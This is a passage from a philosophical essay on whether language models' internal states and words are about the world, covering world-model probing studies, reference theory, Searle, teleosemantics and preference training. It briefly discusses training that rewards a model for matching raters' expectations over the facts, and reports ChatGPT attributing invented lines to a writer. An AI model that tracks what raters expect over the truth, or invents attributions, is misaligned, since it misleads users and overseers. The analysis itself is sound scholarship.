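They nonetheless think the evidence for some shared structure is strong. In one study they review, Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model's categories to a language model's without using any known correct pairs. With ten categories, they could try every possible assignment, and the best-fitting one was sometimes entirely correct. A faster method correctly classified 51 per cent of the images in a standard ten-category collection, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Søgaard claimed that structures can be matched without pairs, but his own experiment used some, so this study supports his claim better. Matching ten categories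 is still a small problem compared with matching a whole vocabulary.

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) extended the comparison to action. They trained a simulated agent to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", in a small two-dimensional grid. The agent's vectors for words came only from learning to imitate correct actions. For each instruction, they found the 15 other instructions with the closest vectors, first in the agent and then in existing language models. The agent shared about 70 per cent of these neighbours with Llama, compared with 13 per cent for random vectors.

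The agreement appears to be coarse, however. The agent and Llama had the same closest neighbour only about 4 per cent of the time. With 5, 10 and 15 neighbours, the overlap was 25, 47 and 70 per cent, growing almost exactly in proportion to the number of neighbours. We would expect this if the two systems agreed on a group of about 20 related instructions but ordered the group differently. Each opening phrase, such as "pick up", begins 18 of the 108 instructions, so the systems may agree on little more than which instructions share words. Milano and Nolfi say that their measures do not assess causal grounding.

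### Linking a word to what is in the context

Unlike these comparisons, *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network can connect a word to something present at the time. It uses transcripts of adults and children talking, which include notes on what was going on. Each word has two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network could learn that "book" in a note was related to "book" in speech only from the data.

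In the test, a note described a child asking for a new book, and the speech began "I love this", with "book" as the correct next word. Wu and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word. During training, surprisal fell much further when the note mentioned a book than when it mentioned something else, such as a toy. How often the two tokens had appeared near each other explained part of this difference early in training, but less and less of it as training continued.

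Wu and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the input. These heads carried information from the word in the note to the position where the network was predicting speech. Switching them off late in training raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, roughly halving the probability of the correct word. Switching off the same number of other heads made almost no difference. An older type of network, which compresses everything it has read into one running state, did not learn the connection.

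The researchers call this symbol grounding, but the "environment" in their main experiment is text. They repeated the test with images and found a smaller effect that depended on similar attention heads. Their only evidence from a full-size commercial-style system is a case study. For the heating plant, the mechanism would matter once a reading is in the model's input. It could help the model output the 62 °C on the gauge instead of the 80 °C that is common in manuals, but it would be just as likely to carry over a reading from a broken gauge.

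### Good predictions from a bad map

The Othello and attention studies show that networks can learn useful structure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers can easily overestimate how much they learn. It gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into any column that isn't full, on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, so a nearly perfect record of legal moves doesn't show that a system has a model of the board.

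Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route had a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes, and the third from random walks through the streets. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and probes recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The first network also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

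A better test uses two routes to the same intersection, on the way to the same destination. The same turns must then be possible after both routes. Vafa and colleagues scored how well the networks followed this rule, with 1 as a perfect score. The networks trained on shortest and near-shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

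Because of this weakness, the shortest-route network handled detours poorly. Without detours, 99 per cent of its routes were valid. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 66 per cent were valid, and when they replaced 10 per cent, 6 per cent were.

On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, but the version trained on championship games did badly, even though both had looked good on earlier tests. So Othello-GPT's success depends heavily on its training data. Random games and random walks visit positions that sensible players and drivers avoid. Most human text is more like the championship games because people mostly describe ordinary situations, so training on it may leave similar gaps.

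Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, replied to the taxi study by examining the random-walk network's activations. They could identify almost every intersection from the activations, which also encoded most of the streets between intersections. When they edited the taxi's position to an intersection one move from its destination, the network chose the correct final turn 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection. This network therefore did contain a good map and use it.

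The network's errors came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position on that map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, and on long, unusual routes the signal for the correct one becomes weak enough for another to interfere. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but success on detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent.

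Their reply corrects Vafa and colleagues' account of one network, but not of the others. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections, and the network failed every journey in their detour test. A researcher who saw only its legal turns and short routes would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

Vafa and colleagues found a related failure in physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law of gravitation determines from the masses and the distance between them. The network's force predictions did not follow that law, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong in different ways for different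 samples of solar systems. The network had apparently learned patterns that were good enough to predict orbits but not forces.

### A shared map can still be wrong

Ramidi and Scharp separate the claim that different networks share a structure from the claim that the structure is accurate. The word "dragon" has almost the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, including words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons fit the same pattern. Networks can share this structure even though dragons don't exist, as long as people write and draw similar things about them.

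John Locke described an experiment in which someone warms one hand, cools the other, and puts both into the same water. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. If every network arranged "hot" and "cold" the same way, that might reflect how human bodies respond to water rather than the water's temperature. As with the identical plants in Leeds and Lyon, a shared arrangement also could not show which tank a sentence is about.

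A structural match with a measured outside standard, such as a street map or a table of coordinates, is evidence that the parts of the structure the researchers checked were accurate at the time of measurement. But Beckmann and colleagues' network had a good map and still sent some taxis down streets that don't exist. And a network trained on last year's routes would keep directing taxis down a street the city closed this morning until somebody gave it new information.

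## Must a system sense the world to think about it?

Some philosophers hold that a network trained only on text can't think about the world, however good its internal map, because it has never seen or touched anything. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2024) reduces the argument to two premises: language models lack senses, and genuine thought requires senses. It would follow that language models lack genuine thought. Chalmers rejects the second premise and has doubts about the first.

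### A thinker without senses

The idea that thought requires senses is old. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume wrote that our simple ideas first come from impressions. But Aristotle and Aquinas applied the idea only to people, since they believed that God and the angels think without sensing. Chalmers asks whether it holds for every possible thinker, because a rule that covers only people wouldn't apply to machines. In his version, anything that thinks must be able to sense or have been able to earlier, which allows for someone who loses every sense and goes on thinking.

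A single possible counterexample would refute the claim that a system must have senses to think. Chalmers calls such a counterexample a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna came close to describing one when he imagined a man created fully formed, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they didn't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. But the man is able to see and touch in other circumstances, and he may feel his body from the inside. Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system that has no senses and begins with arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes.

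We can conceive of a system that thinks without sensing the world, and Chalmers takes this as a reason to think one is possible unless we find something that rules it out. For example, thinking might turn out to have a hidden nature that involves sensing. Chalmers considers several proposals that all thought depends on sensory experience, the environment, the body or movement. In each case he accepts that some thought does, but finds little support for the claim that all of it does. The concept of red is probably partly sensory, but the concept of two doesn't seem to be, and he reads the evidence on human thinking as favouring mathematical representations that aren't tied to any particular sense.

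He admits that these arguments are quick and far from conclusive. Conceivability is weak evidence, since people could once conceive of water without hydrogen. But anyone who says that all thought requires senses should be able to say what sensing contributes to the thought that two plus two is four, which is hard.

Thinking about arithmetic is very different from thinking about a storage tank, though, and Chalmers thinks a pure thinker would have serious limits. It could not fully grasp what "red" or "loud" means, know how to ride a bicycle, or think "that one" about an object in front of it. It probably could not have our concepts of water or Barack Obama, which seem to require some causal connection to them. It could think that there are quantities related by certain laws, which is close to the purely structural knowledge that Newman considered almost empty. Its knowledge would be somewhat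 more substantial than that if it had the concept of a law of nature, because very few sets of ordered pairs are laws. But it could single out a tank in Leeds only by description.

Language removes some of these limits. Chalmers next imagines a pure thinker that can also read and write. From sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it could learn to use the name and to think about Obama, much as people do with someone they have only read about. Obama was part of the reason people wrote those sentences, so the text connects the thinker to him causally. The thinker's grasp of "red" would still be incomplete. Chalmers compares the thinker to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

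Chalmers says that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thinking in language models, but he doesn't claim that they can think. He leaves other objections, such as their possible lack of consciousness or communicative intent, to be discussed separately.

Chalmers also thinks it is unclear whether language models lack senses. Engineers can convert an image file into text, and a powerful text-only model might process it about as well as a model built for images. He is tentatively inclined to count this as a kind of sensing. The thermometer in the tank raises a similar question, because the characters "62 °C" are the same whether a sensor produced them or a stranger typed them on a forum. But only the sensor's output would have been different if the water had been colder.

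### Elms, Peano and the ants

Chalmers's treatment of Obama draws on a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. They argued that a word's referent depends largely on the history of its use in a community, and much less on what the speaker knows. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this view to language models.

Suppose Luke, a student, has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually did. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the text would be true. But Luke has clearly said something false about Peano. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that looked like the same sentence, the tracks wouldn't be about anyone,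 because no history would connect them to Peano.

In Putnam's own example, many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Yet if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that person uses it. The speaker relies on other people who can tell the two trees apart.

Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But they would have been talking about different liquids, because each community had learned and used the word around its own. The difference lies outside both the speakers' heads and the relations between words, which is why Putnam's shuffle of referents could leave those relations untouched.

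If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one mistaken sentence, it is hard to see why a model trained on the same sentence couldn't. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They see some reason to think it does, because models use language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. Ordinary usage is weak evidence, since a model trained to continue human text would write like a member of such a community whether or not it belonged to one.

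Their last example is a man called Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. In time he sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and makes the same mistake about Peano. Most people would probably say he is referring to Peano.

Izzy's case is a good reply to anyone who objects to language models only because they are isolated. But Izzy is also a human being who wants to get out, and that may be why we are willing to say his words refer to things. He presumably also feels hunger and the position of his limbs, and Chalmers counts such bodily feelings as senses. Chalmers thinks a person born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think.

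### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Kripke held that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to call your pet aardvark that, you are no longer referring to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models fail this condition. In their main example, a woman called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If it was false, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though her listeners understood it differently.

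They don't require anyone to think explicitly about conventions. It is enough for a speaker to have internal states that correspond to things, vary with them, and explain what the speaker says. But they argue that models lack even these states. Developers train models to predict tokens, so any beliefs or intentions a model has would be about tokens. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket.

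The point about vectors holds only for the first step of processing, because later layers change each vector according to the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard is also close to what researchers test for when they edit a network's internal states. When researchers changed the taxi's position in the Manhattan network, it produced a turn that suited the new position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the edited state was about tokens for turns, not streets. Describing the training objective doesn't settle whether the state was about tokens or streets.

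Other philosophers doubt that reference needs that intention. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that names in a model's output inherit their reference from the training data, through the same kind of chain that connects Luke to Peano. The aardvark's owner breaks that chain by deciding to use the name for something new, and nothing comparable happens when a model continues the established use. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, also thinks that we shouldn't look to intentions to explain how a model's words refer.

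Pepp's talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* uses a distinction from the philosopher David Kaplan. On a "subjectivist" view, words get their meaning from the speaker's beliefs and intentions. On a "consumerist" view, words already have meaning in the language, and the speaker adopts it. She holds that human language works in both ways and that a model's output has meaning only in the second. This is a real difference from human speech, but it doesn't make the meaning an illusion.

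The consumerist view works well for "Peano" and "elm", but less well for "the tank", because English doesn't determine which tank an operator means. The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Chalmers points out that if someone says "That person is hungry", a thinker without senses can answer "OK, that person" and pick out the same individual. Hattiangadi and Schoubye likewise set aside outputs that rely on the user's prompt for their reference. So when an operator in Leeds asks about her tank, the model's answer may refer to that tank through her question.

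### The brain receives only signals

People can think about ancient Carthage without having experienced it, and about quarks, which nobody has seen. Physicists infer quarks from the traces that particles leave in detectors, and everyone else trusts their reports.

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad calls such examples indirect grounding and says that it depends on direct grounding through the senses. Someone can learn "quark" from words like "small" and "particle" because they have seen and handled small things. The examples therefore show that a word can be grounded without its own sensory connection, but they don't show that a whole vocabulary can be.

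According to the parity argument, receiving only signals can't disqualify a machine from having states about the things that caused them, because brains receive only signals too. Cells at the back of the eye convert light from an apple into electrical signals, and signals from the ear also reach the brain as electrical pulses. The brain has no direct contact with the apple or the sound, yet it has states about them.

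The parity argument refutes one argument against content in machines, but it doesn't show that any machine has content. Brains may meet some other condition that language models don't. When you look at an apple, the signals from your eyes change as soon as you turn your head or somebody takes the apple away. A sentence about an apple stays the same after the apple is gone, and it reaches the model through a writer who chose what to mention. Someone who doubts that models have content can accept the parity argument and appeal to these differences instead.

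In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, connected to a computer that sends it the signals an ordinary brain would receive. Nobody who had seen a tree designed the machinery. Putnam argued that when this brain thinks "tree", it isn't thinking about trees, because no tree has ever played any part in its use of the word. If the word refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer produces the tree-like experiences. An ordinary brain and the brain in the vat could therefore receive the same signals and process them in the same way, yet have thoughts about different things.

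If Putnam is right, what a system's thoughts are about depends partly on where its signals came from. By this standard, a language model is better placed to think about trees than Putnam's brain in a vat, because people who had seen trees wrote much of its training text.

A different vat case shows that someone can think about the world without being able to correct those thoughts. Suppose somebody removes a plant operator's brain overnight and connects it to a computer that simulates her workplace. In the morning she looks at a simulated gauge and thinks that her tank is at 80 °C. Because she worked with the real tank for years, her thought is still about that tank. If the real tank is cold, her thought is false, but she cannot find this out from inside the simulation.

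### Searle inside the robot

One response to the Chinese Room is to give the computer a camera and a body. Searle called this the robot reply and answered it in 1980 by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese characters, and the characters he hands back move the robot's arms, though he doesn't know that. He still only matches shapes and understands nothing. He added that the reply concedes part of his case, because if cameras and motors matter, thinking is more than rearranging symbols.

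His answer applies directly to the heating plant. The model receives a reading from the tank as a few more tokens, and adding sensors only adds more tokens.

One problem with this answer is that Searle plays the part of only one component of the robot. No single nerve cell in your brain knows what an apple is, yet you can think about apples. If the robot's states can't be about apples unless something inside it recognises its signals as being about apples, then your brain's states can't be about apples either.

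Harnad gives a different reply to Searle in *Language Writ Large*. A program is the same whatever carries it out, so Searle can take the place of any computer and report that he understands nothing. But sensing and moving are physical processes, not programs, and Searle can't become a camera or an arm by following rules. So his thought experiment doesn't apply to a machine that can do everything a person can do with words and objects. The reply is weaker for a robot whose camera only turns light into numbers for a program to process, since Searle could do everything else by hand.

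Even if Searle is right about understanding, his argument doesn't rule out a causal link between the apple and the characters he receives from the camera. Those characters change when somebody takes the apple away.

### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". Searle thought that beliefs and other mental states have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Maps and printed sentences have only derived intentionality, because they are about something only because people use them that way. He thought the same was true of computers. If he was right, Harnad's problem remains unsolved for every program, because solving it requires meaning that doesn't depend on interpreters.

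Daniel Dennett replied in the 1980s that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed our brains. Searle's supporters can answer that natural selection has no intentions to pass on. This is a fair objection to Dennett's wording, but they must still explain how brains came to have original intentionality. According to one family of theories, teleosemantics, selection itself can give a state content without anyone intending it.

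Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because of the people who used the name before him, and it would still do so if nobody opened his message. If a model's words work the same way, their meaning depends on the community that used them earlier, not on whoever reads the output. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's use of names belongs to such a chain of users, but holds that the intentions of the model's designers can still give the output meaning and make it true or false.

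These arguments concern the words a model produces. Mandelkern and Linzen note that the words could refer even if the model itself doesn't refer to anything. Stone and Stojnić (2026) go further in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, calling meaning a "low bar" that requires no mind or intentions in the system.

One argument that chatbot outputs have meaning is that we need meaning to say what is wrong with them. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it attributed lines to her that she had never written. On this argument, her complaint makes sense only if the output was about her essays. Sceptics can reply that readers supply this meaning themselves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who consider such outputs meaningless, accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

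### Contact before content

Enactivists think this debate starts in the wrong place, because they hold that minds consist first of all in what living things do in their surroundings. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a strong version in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), on which the simplest minds have no content. An animal that ducks under a branch responds skilfully to it, but need not have an inner description of it that could be true or false. In their view, content appears only with shared practices such as language.

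One argument is that a reliable correlation isn't enough for one thing to represent another. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but it isn't a claim about the age that could be mistaken. This argument counts against the view that language models represent the world because their outputs correlate with it. It also counts against the idea that adding a sensor would solve the problem, because a sensor reading, too, is only correlated with what it measures.

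Enactivists object that language models have the products of human practices but lack the physical interaction with things from which those practices grew. This lack would help explain why text-trained models match human ratings worst on words connected with bodily movement.

But the order in which abilities developed in animals doesn't show that the later ones always need the earlier ones. Children often learn to add by counting on their fingers, though calculators add without them. Chalmers similarly accepts that some thinking depends on bodily action but doubts that all of it does. Hutto and Myin also connect content with public practices, which again raises the question of whether a model takes part in them.

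Enactivism suggests a more demanding answer to that question than "it writes as we do". A child who calls a beech an elm may be standing in front of the tree when somebody corrects her, and she can look again. Taking part in the practice includes being open to correction, both by other people and by what she sees when she looks at the tree. A model trained only on text has records of many such corrections, but it has never been able to look at the tree.

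### Understanding, consciousness and moral status

Showing that a machine's states are about the world would leave open whether it understands or feels anything. Harnad links grounding to a robotic version of the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person both in conversation and in its dealings with objects. In *Language Writ Large* he says that understanding also involves feeling, because it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat. A robot that passed the test would have the abilities it requires, but passing would not show that the robot felt anything or explain feeling. He writes that even if an all-knowing deity told us the robot felt something, we still would not know how or why. He also admits that nobody knows why grounding without feeling would not be enough to pass.

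Coelho Mollo and Millière make the weaker claim that some of a model's internal states can have content. They deny that this implies the model has a mind.

*I, Large Language Model* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses the Chinese Room to argue that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and so isn't enough to establish consciousness. This is a reason not to treat fluent answers as proof of consciousness, but it isn't evidence that a system lacks consciousness.

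Many philosophers think a being matters morally for its own sake if it can feel, or if things can go well or badly for it. On that view, a heating controller would not have a moral claim on us just because its states were reliably about the water in its tank. Chalmers's pure thinker might have one, even though it has never sensed anything, because he imagines it as conscious, with experiences of thinking and reasoning.

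## Does preference training give a model's states content about the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think preference training can give a model's states content about the world. Their argument relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories in which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it to track. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for animals, to explain how a nerve cell could be about something without anyone interpreting it.

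### The frog and the fly

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, certain cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue shoots out. The firing carries information about flies because flies usually cause it. But carrying information isn't enough for representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it.

Information alone also cannot explain how a state could be mistaken. A frog will snap at an air-gun pellet as well as a fly. If the firing were about whatever causes it, it would be about both flies and pellets, and a frog that swallowed a pellet would have made no mistake.

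Teleosemantics explains the mistake by the cells' evolutionary history. Frogs whose cells fired at flies caught food and left more offspring, while firing at pellets never fed a frog. So the firing has the function of indicating flies, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood even when it is too diseased to pump. When a pellet sets off the firing, the cells fail to perform their function, and the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

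In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A state can keep this function despite many errors. They noted in the 2023 version that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. The animals' alarm state is still about predators, even if it is usually wrong.

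Selection can also leave it unclear what a state is about. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether the frog's state represents flies, food, or small dark moving things, because in ordinary ponds the frog's ancestors rarely met one without the others.

### From frogs to language models

A text-trained model receives no input directly from a fly or a tank, so any information it carries about them must be indirect. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this information comes through the people who wrote the text. What people see and do shapes what they write, including the order of their words, since stories tend to mention events in the order they happened. A network trained on this text therefore has states that carry some information about the world. Its connection to the world is long and indirect, but so is a present-day historian's connection to ancient Carthage.

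Preference training is supposed to add the history of selection. Suppose developers ask a model at what temperature water boils in La Paz, which is about 3,600 metres above sea level. The answer is roughly 88 °C. Raters rank several outputs, partly on factual accuracy. If the network has a state that carries information about how the boiling point falls with altitude, outputs that depend on that state will tend to rank higher, and training will strengthen its influence. The state persists because it carries this information. By teleosemantic standards, carrying it is now the state's function, so the state is about boiling points. If the model later outputs 100 °C for La Paz, it has misrepresented the world and not merely produced an unlikely string.

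According to "Large language models and linguistic intentionality" (2024), the difficult step in this argument is showing that a function acquired in training can be directed at things in the world. A language model's immediate function is always to produce the next token. The 2023 version of "The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that the model can also have an "ultimate" function, such as stating facts accurately, which it performs by producing tokens.

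*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) supports this reply by comparing the feedback in the two stages of training. Pretraining rewards only a match with the recorded text, so if somebody wrote on a forum that a tank was at 80 °C when it was at 62 °C, pretraining rewards predicting "80". In preference training, raters can reject a false answer because it is false. The falsity of those earlier answers then helps explain the model's current behavior.

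*Are language models rational?* (2024) allows that a pretrained network's states may already represent the world, but says they might not yet be beliefs, because truth isn't part of their standard of correctness. Training for truthfulness can make truth part of that standard and so turn the states into beliefs. On this view, the states may already have content before preference training, which changes what kind of states they are.

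### Content from prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Their best example is a network that predicts Othello moves. It predicts better if it has states that track the position on the board, so training keeps those states because they track it.

The case works because every game in the training data obeys the rules, so a network that tracks the board gets the same reward as one that reproduces the record. But ordinary text contains mistakes, lies and fiction, and wherever the text and the world differ, pretraining rewards a model for matching the text.

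They also suggest that a model's states may gain content from the prompt. A model can learn a task from a few examples without any change to its stored numbers. For instance, given some colour words paired with the red, green and blue values that produce those colours on a screen, it can supply the values for new words. The examples may set a standard of correctness that depends on the colours themselves, and so give some of the model's states a temporary function. Any content acquired this way would disappear when the task ended.

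### Why a camera or a body may not be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither a body nor several types of input is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its states for "football" would be closely linked to images of pitches and kicking movements. But the network would be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text, and those links alone would not make its states about footballs.

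They made the same point in 2023 about CLIP, a real network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They thought CLIP lacked referential grounding because its training imposed no standard of factual accuracy.

This verdict on CLIP is hard to reconcile with their main argument. Photographers photographed dogs, and people who could see the dogs wrote captions. Training keeps a state that carries information about dogs because it helps the network match photographs to captions. If a rater's judgement can connect training to the world, it is hard to see why a caption writer's can't. And if training on captions selects only for agreement with captions, training on ratings may select only for agreement with raters.

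Coelho Mollo and Millière's examples of systems with bodies are more convincing. SayCan combined a language model with a robot. Given "bring me an apple", the language model produced steps such as "find an apple", and separate software moved the robot. The language model's training did not use the robot's successes or failures, so the robot's movements gave the model's states no new function. In another experiment, a simulated agent looked at unfamiliar objects, received their names, such as "dax", and earned a reward for picking up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this agent as grounded in its virtual world. In their 2026 summary, they say newer vision-language-action models also train perception and action together.

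### Truth or approval?

Raters can compare an output with the world only through their beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) says that truths reach models only through the people who supply the data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the states of pretrained networks represent how words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs rather than the world.

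Animal training provides a famous example of this problem. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse stopped tapping when the questioner made a slight, unintended movement at the right number. If the questioner didn't know the answer, the horse usually got it wrong. By rewarding correct answers, the owner had taught the horse to respond to people's movements rather than to do arithmetic.

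But a model's states aren't necessarily about approval just because training rewards approval. Evolution selects frogs for leaving offspring, but if the theory is right, the frog's cells represent flies, because their firing helped frogs reproduce by helping them catch flies. Approval can also depend on the facts. The water is at 62 °C, so the thermometer shows 62 °C, and the rater believes it and approves the output "62 °C". The water's temperature is then part of the reason the state persisted. Selecting for agreement with human beliefs can therefore also select for tracking the world, provided that the beliefs come from checking.

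The comparison with frogs is imperfect because a frog has hardly any information about its future offspring except through things like flies, whereas a language model has a great deal of information about people. A state that predicted the raters' verdicts perfectly would earn at least as much reward as one that tracked the facts, because training bases reward on the verdicts. So whether preference training gives a model's states content about the world depends on what information the model had and what the raters did when their expectations differed from the facts.

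### Four ways to train a model about a tank

Suppose developers want a model to report the temperature of the water in a tank. In the simplest arrangement, the model has no sensor and the raters see only its answers. The raters know that such tanks are usually at about 80 °C, so they approve "80 °C". Training then favours a state that tracks the usual figure. If the raters had a thermometer, training could improve the model's guess about typical tanks, but it could not select a state for carrying information about today's temperature, because nothing in the model varies with it.

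Suppose the model receives a sensor reading, but the raters see only its answers. On a cold morning the reading is 62 °C and the model outputs "62 °C". This looks wrong to the raters, so they mark it down. The network has a state that tracks the temperature, but training weakens that state's influence on the output and strengthens the influence of any state that tracks what the raters expect to read.

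If the raters have a reference thermometer and the developers vary the water between 40 °C and 90 °C, training favours a state that tracks the temperature, because the raters approve an output only if it matches the water's temperature.

In most real arrangements, the rater would sometimes read the thermometer and sometimes rely on expectation. Suppose there are 100 questions, and in 90 of them the water is at the temperature the rater expects. In those 90, tracking the water and tracking the rater's expectation earn the same reward, so only the other ten can favor one over the other. If the rater reads the thermometer in eight of those ten and relies on expectation in two, tracking the water earns approval 98 times and tracking expectation 92 times. If the rater reads it in only two, the totals are reversed, though 92 of the rater's 100 verdicts still agree with the thermometer. A high rate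 of correct ratings therefore doesn't show that training selected for tracking the truth.

Similarly, Reynolds says that rater feedback can correct a model's errors about something only if the raters' judgement draws on a source that is sensitive to that thing, such as records, tool results or the outcomes of actions. He also warns against the opposite mistake of treating a reward based on an independent checker as if it were only somebody's approval.

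Teleosemantics makes a state's content depend on its history. Suppose two networks contain exactly the same numbers, but developers trained one with the thermometer and a random number generator happened to produce the other. According to teleosemantics, only the trained network has states about the temperature, even though both give the same outputs and do equally well on any test. Some philosophers think this counts against the theory. Under the theory, engineers can measure a network's reliability by comparing its outputs with a thermometer, but they can't establish what its states are about that way.

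### Borrowed contact

Cojocariu accepts that training selects some states over others, but argues that it selects them for linguistic adequacy. A frog that misses the fly goes hungry, so the animal that has the state also suffers the consequences when that state is wrong. With a language model, only the raters are in contact with the world, and the network receives a number that raises or lowers the probability of similar text. He concludes that the model's connection to the world merely derives from the raters' connection.

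However, getting its standard of success from people doesn't seem to rule out a model's states having content. A dog can be trained to sit when it smells explosives. The dog has no use for explosives, and its trainer, who knows where the samples are, decides when it gets a treat. Yet it seems natural to say that the dog is detecting explosives, and that it makes a mistake when it sits in front of an empty suitcase.

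The second part of Cojocariu's objection concerns the kind of contact the dog has with the samples when it smells them. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly is gone, which Cojocariu calls causal coupling. Fires are only distant causes of a language model's states for "fire", a relation Cojocariu calls causal ancestry.

This difference between a frog and a text-only model matters a great deal for correction. It is less clear that it matters for content, since the historian isn't coupled to Carthage either. The objection is also much weaker once the model receives the tank's sensor readings, because cooling the water will then change the model's states. Cojocariu would probably disagree, because he, like the enactivists, puts an organism's own encounters with things before language, and he argues that adding a camera to a network trained on batches of data doesn't provide such encounters.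 But that requirement is stronger than the one teleosemantics makes, and the frog example doesn't establish it.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because there is no breathable air outside. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and will do so until developers train it on text from Mars. He takes this to show that the model's states track text about a world and not the world itself.

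But a frog moved to a room full of pellets would also keep snapping. Teleosemantics counts this as a mistake because the frog's state is still about flies. Similarly, the model's states could still be about going outside even if its advice were dangerously out of date. The Mars example is much better evidence that the model can't detect its own errors than that its states lack content about the world.

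### Harnad's reply

In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) answered the abstract of the paper's first version point by point, after skimming the rest. He agreed that the connection between words and their referents is the central issue. For him, this connection is the ability to recognise and handle the things that words refer to, and no history of ratings gives a text-only model that ability. He also denied that using vectors changes the problem, because a computer does vector arithmetic by manipulating symbols whose shapes are arbitrary. He wrote that a chatbot's words, like those of Apple's voice assistant Siri, mean something to us but nothing to the system.

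Harnad suspected that Coelho Mollo and Millière meant something different by grounding than he did, and he was partly right. They claim that some of a model's states have content, not that its words mean anything to it. For example, a frog's cells could have content about flies without flies meaning anything to the cells.

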